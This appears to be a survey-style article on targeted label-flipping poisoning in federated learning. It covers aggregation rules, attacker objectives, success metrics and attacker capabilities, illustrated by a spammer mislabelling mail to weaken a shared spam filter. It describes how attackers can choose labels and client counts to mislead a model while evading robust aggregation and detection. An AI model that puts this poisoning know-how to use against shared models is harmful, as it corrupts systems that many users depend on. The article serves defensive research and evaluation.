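# Threat models for targeted label poisoning in federated learning

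## How federated training works and where false labels enter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type make good training data, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. When Avent, Kairouz and colleagues surveyed the field in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Google was already using the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for features of iOS 13. They distinguish cross-device federations, which can include billions of phones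 or sensors, from cross-silo federations, in which up to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together.

Keeping the data away from the server also keeps the labels away from it. A label is the answer the model should learn to predict for a training example, and a client can attach false labels without anybody seeing. Suppose a mail provider trains a spam filter on its users' mailboxes, and the "spam" and "not spam" buttons supply the labels. A spammer opens or hijacks some accounts and marks the spam in them as legitimate mail. If enough of these false labels affect the shared filter, spam starts landing in everybody's inbox. Here spam is the source class (the true class of the messages under attack), and legitimate mail is the target class (the wrong class the spammer wants the filter to assign them).

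### One training round

In each training round, the server picks a set of clients, which in phone applications are usually devices that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. It sends them a training program and the current global model, a shared classifier made up of a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client runs the program on its own examples, adjusting the parameters so that the model's answers fit the local labels better. The clients return their results, and the server combines them into the global model for the next round. For phone applications, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a million or more, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model settles.

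The formula by which the server combines the results is the aggregation rule. The standard one, federated averaging, takes a weighted mean:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ the parameters that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ its number of training examples, and $N_t$ the total number of examples among the selected clients. The weights $n_k / N_t$ add up to one. If three mailboxes with 100, 300 and 600 messages take part, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. McMahan and colleagues' original pseudocode divides by the total over all clients, while *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the version above. The server can equally well average the updates $u_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, which are the differences between the parameters each client sends back and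 those it received, and add the result to the old model.

Federated averaging combines separately trained neural networks by averaging their parameters, and it relies on every selected client starting the round from the same global model. McMahan and colleagues showed why this matters by averaging two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full training set than either network alone when they had started from the same ones. A client with false labels also starts from the global model, so the server can average in what that client has learned as easily as what the others have learned.

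### Where the labels come from

McMahan and colleagues list labels that come naturally from user behaviour as one feature of a problem well suited to federated learning. When someone types, the word they type next is the correct label for next-word prediction. A photo app can record which pictures people share or delete, and a spam button records which messages they mark as spam. Collecting labels this way takes little effort, but it lets whoever holds the device choose them.

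A false label affects training through the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For each message, the classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the recorded label $y$. If a spam message is labeled "spam", the client lowers the loss by making "spam" more probable for similar messages. If the message is falsely labeled "legitimate", the same code, running correctly, makes "legitimate" more probable for those messages.

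Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, turned this into a precise attack called label flipping. Every malicious client relabels all its examples of the source class as the target class, without changing the examples themselves. In their image-recognition experiments, for instance, images of aeroplanes were labelled as birds. The server is honest and the training software is unmodified. The attacker does not need to know the model's type or parameters, so someone with no technical skill can carry out the attack. An attacker who can only change labels on the clients it controls is called a label-only attacker.

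The server never receives the messages, so it cannot compare them with their labels. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. The provider can still test the finished filter on its own mail, which would reveal a large jump in missed spam but not which accounts were responsible.

Even someone who looked inside the mailboxes could not always tell a single deliberately false label from an honest difference of opinion or a mistake. People disagree about which newsletters are spam, and they sometimes hit the wrong button. Avent and colleagues list both personal differences in labelling and accidental mislabelling among the ordinary conditions of federated data.

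### Data that differ from client to client

Mailboxes differ from one person to the next, but much of machine-learning theory assumes that every client's data are a random sample from one common pool. Researchers call data that differ in this way heterogeneous, or non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"), and the survey by Avent and colleagues sorts the differences into several types. In mail, some people get far more spam than others. Spam in Portuguese reads differently from spam in English. Writing style varies even where everyone agrees on what spam is. Two people may label the same message differently, and one mailbox may hold forty messages while another holds forty thousand.

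Few researchers have a real federation to experiment on, so they cut up a public dataset and pretend that the pieces are clients. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, which left most clients with only two of the ten digits. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, replaced this all-or-nothing split with an adjustable one. For each client they draw a list $q$ of class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose outcomes are themselves lists of proportions adding up to one:

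$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

The list $p$ holds the overall class proportions, and the number $\alpha > 0$ sets how closely clients follow them. When $\alpha$ is very large, every client has nearly the same mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. For a filter with equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the standard deviation of a mailbox's spam share is $\sqrt{0.25/(\alpha+1)}$. This is about 5 percentage points at $\alpha = 100$, 35 at $\alpha = 1$ and 48 at $\alpha = 0.1$, where 50 would mean that every mailbox held only one kind of mail.

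Hsu and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, equally among 100 clients. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ shrank and the clients' data became more skewed. In the most skewed setting, plain federated averaging reached 30.1%, and having the server carry over part of earlier rounds' updates raised that to 76.9%. These are 2019 figures for a small network, but they show that differences between clients' data can severely reduce accuracy even without an attacker.

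Another common recipe is easy to confuse with that of Hsu and colleagues. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, a 2023 paper on choosing clients, draws the clients' shares of each class from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ and divides that class's examples accordingly. Clients then differ in their number of examples as well as their class mix, so federated averaging gives them unequal weights. The two recipes also scale $\alpha$ differently. Hsu and colleagues spread $\alpha$ over the classes, so with ten equally common classes $\alpha = 1$ puts a parameter of 0.1 on each, while the class-by-class recipe gives every client the full $\alpha$. Two experiments that both report $\alpha = 0.5$ may therefore have simulated quite different federations.

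The split matters to a label flipper because a client without source-class examples has nothing to flip. At a small $\alpha$, the attack's effect therefore depends heavily on which clients the experimenter happens to declare malicious. Both splitting methods vary how many examples of each class a client holds but keep every example's original label, so they omit honest disagreement about labels, the kind of heterogeneity that most resembles an attack.

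### Kinds of poisoning

Marking spam as legitimate is data poisoning, because the attacker corrupts a client's training data and lets training run as normal. A more capable spammer could use model poisoning, rewriting the mail app to send the server whatever numbers the spammer chooses. The extreme case is the Byzantine attacker, whose clients may send any update. Every corrupted dataset produces some update, so a Byzantine attacker could achieve anything a data poisoner with the same clients could. In 2019, it was an open question whether the reverse holds. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no formal result. They also pointed out that an attacker may be able to poison the data of many more clients than it can reprogram, which could make up for the weaker method.

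Some attacks do not fall clearly on either side of this line. Xie and colleagues describe a data attack in which a client overstates its number of examples to get more weight in the average. The label-only attacker cannot do this, because the unmodified software reports the true number.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attacker wants the filter to misclassify both spam and legitimate mail. A targeted attacker wants the filter to pass spam as legitimate but otherwise keep working, partly because a filter that fails everywhere gets noticed. A backdoor attacker, in the narrow sense, wants spam to pass only when it contains a planted trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and has to put that trigger into each message it later sends.

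The literature does not use the terms "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" consistently. Avent and colleagues treat them as synonyms, and their first example is a model that classifies a green car as a bird once somebody adds a small visual mark to the picture. Xie and colleagues list label flipping and trigger backdoors separately. A "semantic" backdoor falls between those two. It needs no added mark because the trigger is a feature that some inputs already have, so the model might classify all green cars as birds or let through all spam about one brand of watch. Below, "targeted" describes attacks that make the model classify inputs of the source class as the target class with no trigger.

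### Rules for combining updates

Plain averaging has no defence against a model poisoner. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can make the average equal any vector $U$ it chooses. With $n$ equally weighted clients, it sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other clients' updates. The proof assumes that the attacker sees those updates. A label-only attacker could not do this even if it saw them, because its update must come from ordinary training.

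Robust aggregation rules replace averaging with methods less sensitive to outlying updates. Five of them recur in the literature on label flipping. Let $f$ be the number of malicious clients the server prepares for.

- Krum, from the same paper by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. It keeps the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest.
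- Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case $m = 1$.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients, separately for each parameter.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values for each parameter and averages what is left.
- Norm bounding shrinks any update longer than a set limit down to that limit, then averages as usual.

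*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) formally defines the median and the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the standard analysis, in which the trimmed mean achieves the better error rate but the median needs weaker assumptions.

A toy calculation with one parameter and five clients of equal size shows how the rules behave. The four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.10. The fifth sends either −10, as a crude model poisoner might, or 0.6, a milder shift that relabelled data could plausibly produce.

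| Rule | Result if the fifth client sends −10 | Result if it sends 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −1.12 | 1.00 |
| Krum ($f=1$) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum ($f=1$, $m=4$) | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Norm bounding (limit 1.5) | 0.58 | 1.00 |

When the poisoned value is −10, every robust rule beats the average, and Multi-Krum recovers the honest mean exactly. None of them beats the average when the poisoned value is 0.6, and Multi-Krum even discards the honest 1.5 and keeps the poisoned value. This example uses five made-up numbers, so it proves nothing about real networks, but it illustrates a problem with rules that look for outliers, which is that with heterogeneous data the outlier may be an honest client.

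In their proof, Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients' updates are independent draws from one distribution, which heterogeneous data violate. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, using a slightly different neighbour count. Their guarantee allows honest updates to differ. It limits the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest updates to a constant times the spread of those updates, so it permits more error when honest clients differ more.

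Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are also hard to combine with secure aggregation, because they compare the individual updates that it hides. In 2019 Avent and colleagues described combining them efficiently as largely an open problem. They suggested that norm bounding could work with secure aggregation through cryptographic proofs that each update stays within the limit, but making such proofs efficient enough was still a research topic. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) later built a secure aggregation scheme around Multi-Krum.

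## The attacker's goal and how success is measured

Whether any of these rules stops a label flipper depends on what the attacker wants and on what counts as getting it. Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024), in *Partner in Crime*, write the goal in one line:

$$\max_{w}\; P\left(f_w(x) = t \mid y = s\right)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true class, $s$ is the source class, $t$ is the target class, and $f_w(x)$ is the class that a model with parameters $w$ assigns to $x$. For the mail filter, this is the probability that the model classifies a spam message as legitimate mail.

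The formula describes what the attacker wants, but the attacker can't solve it directly, because maximising over $w$ means choosing the model's parameters. If it could, the task would be trivial. In the aeroplane-to-bird attack, a model that answers "bird" to every photograph scores a perfect 1. That model also gets nine out of ten photographs wrong in a balanced ten-class test, so nobody would keep using it. Sun and colleagues assume a more limited attacker. Their method requires only changing existing labels on compromised clients, which they assume make up less than 33% of the total. Later in the paper they add that the attack should affect only the source class, a condition missing from the formula.

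### Choosing labels instead of parameters

A label-only attacker chooses labels. Let $\tilde y$ be the full list of labels it puts on its clients' training examples, and $y$ the list of original ones. Federated training turns the chosen labels, together with everybody else's data, into a final model. Chance also plays a part, mainly through the server's selection of clients in each round. Write $S$ for the whole sequence of selections and $w(\tilde y, S)$ for the final parameters. The corrected problem is

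$$\max_{\tilde y}\; \mathbb{E}_S\Big[P\big(f_{w(\tilde y, S)}(x) = t \mid y = s\big)\Big]$$

subject to the following limit for every class $c \neq s$:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_c(w(y, S))\big] - \mathbb{E}_S\big[R_c(w(\tilde y, S))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

$R_c$ is the recall of class $c$, the share of its inputs that the model classifies correctly. The limit compares the attacked model with the one the same federation would have produced from the original labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of recall the attacker will accept. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, no class except the source may lose more than two percentage points of recall on average, which rules out the model that labels every input a bird.

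The limit doesn't constrain the attacker in a two-class spam filter, because a filter that passes every message has perfect recall on legitimate mail. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would have to limit how much spam gets through or target a narrower source class, such as spam for one brand of watch.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) formulates untargeted data poisoning similarly for a single round. The attacker chooses poisoned data $D_p$, and the client trains on it to produce the update $A(D_p, w_t) - w_t$, where $A$ is the training algorithm and $w_t$ is the current global model. The attacker wants the server's combined update to be as far as possible from the average of the honest updates. This objective rewards any kind of damage, so it cannot represent a targeted goal such as making the model classify aeroplanes as birds.

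Solving the corrected problem exactly is infeasible. One mailbox with 100 messages allows $2^{100}$ labellings, about $10^{30}$, and comparing even two of them would require rerunning the whole federation with the honest clients' private data. Attackers therefore use the heuristic of relabelling every source-class example as the target class, though nothing guarantees that this is the best choice. Sun and colleagues' BoTPA attack also gives fractional labels to examples from other classes that resemble the source. In a dog-to-cat attack, for example, it might label a picture of a horse as 80% horse and 20% cat, a kind of label that a spam button could not record.

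The expectation over $S$ is needed because the result of a run depends a good deal on chance. In Tolpegin and colleagues' aeroplane-to-bird attack, final recall on aeroplanes was 73.9% when at least one malicious client took part in the last round and 82.45% when none did. Their default federation has 50 clients, five of them malicious, and the server selects five per round. If it selects at random, 58% of final rounds contain no malicious client, so a single run is weak evidence of how effective the attack is.

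An attacker might reasonably maximise something other than an average. A spammer planning one large mailing might care more about the chance that the filter performs badly on that particular day. Experimenters also average over the choice of malicious clients. Tolpegin and colleagues drew those clients at random in each of ten runs. When clients' data were heterogeneous, Sun and colleagues used 20 runs, with the same malicious clients for the plain and boosted attacks in each run to make the comparison fair. A real attacker has only the clients it controls, so when data are heterogeneous its prospects may be much better or worse than the published average.

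### Four versions of the goal

Papers that study the same relabelling give the attacker different goals. Tolpegin and colleagues' attacker wants the final model to have high errors on particular classes. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022), the attacker wants the model to perform as poorly as possible on source-class inputs. The attacker in *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) has the more demanding goal of making the model give source-class inputs one specified wrong label without much loss of overall performance.

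Suppose an attack is meant to make a model classify aeroplanes as birds, but the model classifies most aeroplanes as ships instead. The attack has succeeded under the goals of Tolpegin and colleagues and of Jebreel and colleagues, but failed under those of Sun and colleagues and of Sameera and colleagues.

Shejwalkar and colleagues offer a vocabulary for such differences. They describe an attacker's objective by three attributes:

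- Security violation is either integrity, where the attacker evades detection without disrupting normal service, or availability, where it spoils the service for legitimate users.
- Attack specificity is discriminate if the attacker wants errors on a particular set or class of inputs, and indiscriminate if it wants errors on all or most inputs.
- Error specificity is specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and generic if any wrong class will do.

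All four goals are discriminate because each singles out certain classes. They differ in their requirements for the wrong label and for the other classes.

| Goal stated by | Error specificity | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Specific | Absent from the formula, spared in the text |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Generic | Little influence is desirable, to avoid detection |
| Jebreel and colleagues | Generic | Not part of the goal |
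| Sameera and colleagues | Specific | Overall performance must hold up |

The entry for Tolpegin and colleagues follows their threat model, although they describe the flip itself as meant to make the model more likely to mistake aeroplanes for birds, which is a specific error. Sameera and colleagues also write the attacker's goal as a formula, in which the model outputs $t$ for every source-class input and the true class for every other input. Hardly any real classifier could meet that goal, because even an unattacked one makes mistakes, so the formula is best read as an ideal that the attacker tries to approach.

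The type of security violation depends on what the classes mean to the people using the model. A spammer who gets spam through the filter commits an integrity violation, because the spam evades detection while legitimate mail still arrives. If the source and target classes are swapped, a firm could get newsletters, including a competitor's, sent to the spam folder. The mathematics is identical, but this is an availability violation because legitimate users lose mail they wanted.

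Shejwalkar and colleagues write that targeted attacks can be of either kind, but their overview diagram labels them only as availability attacks, and their table ties availability to test inputs that the attacker has not modified. By that criterion, even the spammer's attack would count as an availability attack, because label flipping works on unmodified spam. The definition by purpose is therefore more useful here.

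### Counting success

All the main measures of a targeted attack come from sorting test inputs by true class and by the model's answer. Let $n_s$ be the number of source-class test inputs and $n_{sj}$ the number of those that the model assigns to class $j$. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{n_{st}}{n_s}, \qquad \text{source-class recall} = \frac{n_{ss}}{n_s}$$

Sun et al. and Jebreel et al. both use this definition of the attack success rate. Source-class recall is also called source-class accuracy. The attack success rate and source-class recall add up to one only if no source-class input is assigned to a third class. A spam filter with two classes has no third class, so every spam message it misses counts as a success for the attacker, and either rate can be calculated from the other. With ten classes, one rate can change without a matching change in the other.

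Models confuse classes even without an attack. The clean confusion rate is the attack success rate measured on a model trained without an attack, and it varies widely between pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, whose test set has 1,000 images per class, Tolpegin and colleagues' unattacked model classified 200 dogs as cats, 56 cars as trucks and 16 aeroplanes as birds, which gives clean confusion rates of 20%, 5.6% and 1.6%. An attack success rate of 20% would therefore be a large increase over the clean rate for aeroplanes classified as birds, but no increase for dogs classified as cats.

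Subtracting the clean confusion rate from the success rate gives the part that the attack added. This matters most when the success rate is low. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) report in *Federated Art Chase* that the FLTrust defence cut the success rate of label flipping against a sketch classifier from 12.6% to 0.8%. Some or all of the remaining 0.8% could be mistakes that the classifier also makes when nobody attacks.

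Global accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly. With ten equally common classes, it is the average of the ten recalls, so a 10-point drop in one class's recall lowers global accuracy by only 1 point. This makes it a poor way to detect a targeted attack, but a reasonable first check on whether the attacker has kept other damage within its limit. Checking each class would be better, since a small loss of global accuracy could also come from a large loss in one class that the attack isn't meant to affect.

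### A worked example

In a hypothetical ten-class problem, each class has 1,000 test inputs. Without an attack, the model classifies 800 source-class inputs correctly, assigns 120 to the target class and spreads 80 over the other eight classes. Two hypothetical attacks, A and B, both leave average recall on the nine non-source classes at 80%.

| | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
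| Source inputs classified correctly | 800 | 550 | 550 |
| Source inputs assigned to the target class | 120 | 150 | 370 |
| Source inputs assigned elsewhere | 80 | 300 | 80 |
| Source-class recall | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Attack success rate | 12% (clean confusion rate) | 15% | 37% |
| Success rate minus clean confusion rate | 0 points | 3 points | 25 points |
| Global accuracy | 80% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

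Attack A cuts recall by 25 points but raises the success rate by only 3. Of the 250 correct answers the model lost, 220 became errors that are useless to a specific-error attacker. Attack B cuts recall by the same amount, but all 250 lost answers become the error the attacker wanted. Recall and global accuracy are identical for the two attacks, so a paper that reported only those metrics would not show this difference.

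The subtraction gives only a net change, since attack A may have moved some of the original 120 inputs out of the target class and more than 30 new ones into it. A difference of 3 points on 1,000 inputs is also only about twice its standard error, assuming the two measurements are independent, and retraining the model adds more variation. The unattacked run therefore needs to be repeated as many times as the attacked one.

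Jebreel and colleagues tested the median as a defence in a federation where each client held only one class of handwritten digit. The median kept the attack success rate at 0% in most cases, so it would have looked excellent by that measure alone, but it did poorly on test loss, global accuracy or source-class accuracy. They conclude that a defence has to do well on all the measures at once.

Sameera and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the model to give source-class inputs one specified wrong label, but they report source-class recall and the F1 score rather than an attack success rate. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its recall and precision, where precision is the share of inputs assigned to the class that belong to it. Neither metric shows which wrong class the model assigned to source inputs, so the results can show that a defence protects the source class but not whether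 the attacker reached its stated goal.

Tolpegin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their measurements support. They report that the attack lowered recall on the source class, raised it somewhat on the target class and hardly changed it elsewhere, and they infer that the model was classifying source-class inputs as the target class. This is plausible, because a model that predicts "bird" more often will also recognise more real birds. But recall for a class counts only inputs that truly belong to it, so if the model had started classifying aeroplanes as ships, recall on ships would not have changed. Comparing the number of aeroplanes classified as birds after the attack with the clean count they already had would have shown whether the inference was correct.

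### Relative gains and other uses of "success rate"

Sun and colleagues compare their boosted attack with plain relabelling through the relative increase in attack success rate:

$$\text{relative increase} = \frac{B - V}{V}$$

$V$ is the success rate of the plain attack and $B$ that of the boosted one. On CIFAR-10 with a malicious share of 20%, boosting raised the success rate from 19.4% to 27.5% for one pair of classes and from 7.1% to 15.2% for another. Both gains are 8.1 points, but the relative increases are 41.8% and 115.1%. The paper calls the second pair its "best case" because it ranks pairs by relative increase, which favours those on which the plain attack rarely succeeded.

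The plain success rate also includes the clean confusion rate. If, to take an illustrative figure, 5 of the 7.1 points were clean confusion, the plain attack would have added 2.1 points and the boosted attack 10.2. The relative increase would then be 386%, while the absolute gain would still be 8.1 points. Absolute gains are therefore safer to compare, and a relative increase is hard to interpret without the two rates used to calculate it.

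Jebreel and colleagues also measure stability, because a federation may use an intermediate model before training ends. Their coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of source-class accuracy over the training rounds, divided by the mean. It must be read alongside the accuracy itself, since a model with 20% accuracy in every round would score as perfectly stable. The ratio is undefined if accuracy is zero in every round, which happened with some of the defences they tested.

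"Attack success rate" can refer to different quantities. In work on trigger backdoors, it is usually the share of inputs carrying the trigger, which can come from many classes, that the model assigns to the target class. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024), which covers attacks on models for computer networks, reports one label-flipping result with an accuracy of 0.0537 and a success rate of 0.9457, and another with an accuracy of 0.9204 and a success rate of 0.0797. Each pair adds up to almost exactly one, so the success rate there appears to be the overall error rate. A success rate of 95% would then mean that the model misclassifies nearly every input, which a targeted attacker would consider a failure.

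### Other attacks called label flipping

"Label flipping" has a similar problem. Besides relabelling one class as another, the name covers several attacks that change the labels of every class.

The simplest relabeling rule adds one to each label. This is the default in FLTest, a software tool for testing federated learning, according to its documentation page, SEED-VT's *Attacks*. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the tool changes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, with 9 becoming 0. It also accepts a fixed mapping from chosen classes to others, so the same setting can produce the source-to-target attack or a very different one.

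Another version reverses the order of the classes, giving class $y$ the label $C-1-y$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, 0 swaps with 9, 1 with 8, and so on to 4 with 5. Shejwalkar and colleagues take this rule from Fang and colleagues and use it only when $C$ is even, because with an odd number the middle class would keep its true label. For odd $C$ they give the rule $C-y$, but if classes are numbered from zero, applying it literally would give class 0 the label $C$, which does not exist.

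Shejwalkar and colleagues also introduce a version that picks a label for each example separately. The attacker trains a stand-in for the global model, for instance on its own clients' data, and gives each example the label to which this model assigns the lowest probability. These labels are meant to produce a large training loss and therefore a large update. In their experiments, which of the two versions did more harm depended on the dataset. A targeted attacker wants the same wrong answer every time, so it has no particular use for the least probable label.

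In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021), malicious clients replace the true labels on between 25% and 100% of their data with labels chosen at random from the other three classes.

The table shows what each version does to an image of a handwritten 7.

| Version | Label given to a 7 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source to target, 7 to 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
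| Add one | 8 | All change |
| $C-1-y$ | 2 | All change |
| Random wrong label | Any digit except 7 | All may change |
| Least probable label | Depends on the image and the stand-in model | All may change |

Only the top row is a discriminate attack in Shejwalkar and colleagues' sense. In the other rows, every class can be a source, so the success rate for one pair of classes would measure only a small part of the effect. The top row still differs from the others when there are only two classes. Adding one to each label and reversing the label order then both swap the labels, so the attacker marks spam as legitimate and legitimate mail as spam. The spammer in the running example would only mark spam as legitimate, since it gains nothing from a filter that discards legitimate mail.

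"Label flipping" sometimes refers to attacks that do not change training labels. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attacker that tries to inject a model that answers 3 for a 0, 4 for a 1 and so on through all ten digits. The paper's label-flip success rate measures how often the attacked network gives these answers. Sameera and colleagues include a "clean-label" variant in their overview, in which the attacker cannot alter labels but may add noise to the training inputs. By the definition used here, this variant is data poisoning but not label flipping.

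## What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model has to specify what the attacker knows and can do, as well as what it wants. Two spammers with the same goal for a shared filter pose very different threats if one mislabels mail in a few mailboxes while the other has reverse-engineered the mail app, inspects each global model it receives and coordinates a thousand accounts. The table lists the dimensions that recur in the literature and fills them in for the attacker that Tolpegin and colleagues assume.

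| Dimension | Possible values | Tolpegin and colleagues' attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | Hidden; outputs visible; old parameters visible; current parameters visible | Needs no knowledge of it |
| Other clients' data | None; all | None |
| Aggregation rule | Unknown; known | Needs no knowledge of it |
| Access to its own clients | Labels; features; sample counts; training code; updates | Training data, of which it changes only the labels |
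| Timing | Offline; online | Offline in the main experiments |
| Collusion | None; across rounds; within a round | A shared source and target class |
| Number of clients | From a single client to a large share | 2% to 50% of 50 clients, usually 10% |
| Participation | By chance; more often than others; every round | By chance, or more often in some experiments |

### What the attacker can see

Avent and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the global model. A black-box attacker cannot inspect the parameters but may see the model's outputs for given inputs. A stale white-box attacker has an old copy of the model, for instance from a client that took part in an earlier round. A white-box attacker can read the current parameters. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) uses nearly the same levels. Shejwalkar and colleagues use only two. Their no-box attacker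 sees neither parameters nor outputs, while their white-box attacker sees both whenever the server selects at least one of its clients.

An attacker may know every client's data (full knowledge) or only the compromised clients' data (partial knowledge). Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only partial knowledge, because they regard access to every client's data as impractical in a deployed system. Partial knowledge is enough for Sun and colleagues' BoTPA attack, in which the attacker pools the malicious clients' relabelled data and trains a stand-in model on it before federated training begins. The attacker then uses this model to find classes whose updates resemble those of the source class. Data can thus partly replace access to the global model, although a stand-in trained on five Portuguese mailboxes would be little help in predicting how the shared filter handles English.

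*XFED* (2026) separates attacks tailored to a known aggregation rule from those that work without knowing it. Plain label flipping belongs to the second group, but knowing the rule could help an attacker decide how many labels to change. In the data poisoning attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker does this by adjusting the amount of mislabelled data so that the resulting update gets past the server's rule.

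That attacker is supposedly "no-box", so the term allows some knowledge. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the attacker knows the model's architecture. Its definition of no-box rules this out, but its later description allows either, and the experiments cover both cases.

### What the attacker can change

An attacker may change only labels because they lack the skill to do more, like the non-experts Tolpegin and colleagues consider, or because software blocks everything else.

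*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) depends on such software. In this defence, each client measures the global model's accuracy on its own labels and reports the result, and the server stops trusting clients whose accuracy stays unusually low. The defence fails if attackers can fake this report, so the paper assumes that they cannot alter the training code, the update or the report. It acknowledges that this requires protected hardware or attestation, which lets an app prove to the server that nobody has modified it.

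Clean-label attackers can change only features, so they are not simply stronger or weaker than attackers who can change only labels. They may be restricted this way because a certification process checks the labels, as *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give malware detection as an example in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious.

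An attacker may also be able to add examples, though this is more than a label-only attacker can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues let a data poisoner hold up to 100 times as much data as the average client. Under federated averaging, a client with 100 times the average amount of data would have a weight of 100/149, or 67%, among 49 average clients. A spammer could attempt this by filling its own mailbox with junk and marking it as legitimate. Capping how much data each client may contribute would help, but checking for false counts would not, because the app would report the true number of messages.

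Data poisoning becomes model poisoning when the attacker controls the training code or the update. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate what this control adds with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A model poisoner can send a derivative of 7, which no training example can produce. The example proves that a data poisoner cannot produce some updates, but it doesn't show how much this limits an attacker who only wants spam classified as legitimate mail.

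Attackers also differ in when they can use their access. An offline attacker poisons its clients once, before training starts, but the false labels stay on the devices, and each client trains on them again whenever the server selects it. An online attacker keeps adapting the poison as training proceeds.

This division does not fit mailboxes well, because new messages keep arriving. A spammer who marks every new spam message as legitimate acts continually but never adapts. Avent and colleagues' distinction between static and dynamic attacks fits this case better, since it depends only on whether the attacker can change its plan.

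### How many clients, and in which rounds

Tolpegin and colleagues list three ways to obtain malicious clients: adding devices, compromising other people's devices and bribing their owners. How much influence these clients give the attacker depends on the federation. Avent and colleagues point out that a single client may be insignificant among millions of phones but have an enormous effect among a handful of hospitals.

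Malicious clients may also coordinate. Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion within one round from collusion across rounds, in which earlier participants pass information to later ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that compromised clients can exchange both data and updates, whereas *XFED* studies model poisoners that do not collude. Plain label flipping needs little coordination, because the clients only have to agree once on a source and a target class.

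However many clients the attacker has, they affect a round only if the server selects them. Suppose a federation has $N$ clients, $M$ of them malicious, and the server draws $K$ at random without repetition. The probability that a round includes at least one malicious client is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-M}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

With Tolpegin and colleagues' default values of $N=50$, $M=5$ and $K=5$, this probability is $1 - 1{,}221{,}759/2{,}118{,}760$, or about 42%. For a very large population, the formula simplifies to $1-(1-M/N)^K$. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and each round includes 50 clients, the probability is $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 5%.

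The next table adds two more federations and shows how much weight a malicious client has, assuming that all clients hold equally many examples.

| Federation | Malicious share | Clients per round | Rounds with a malicious client | Weight of one selected client | Average malicious weight per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clients | 10% | 5 | 42% | 20% | 10% |
| Very large | 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
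| Very large | 0.1% | 5,000 | 99% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 10 organisations, all taking part | 10% | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Selecting more clients makes a malicious client more likely to take part but reduces its weight. These effects cancel out, so the average malicious weight always equals the share of clients that are malicious. The chance of a malicious client taking part is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's influence, though it determines how unevenly that influence is spread over time.

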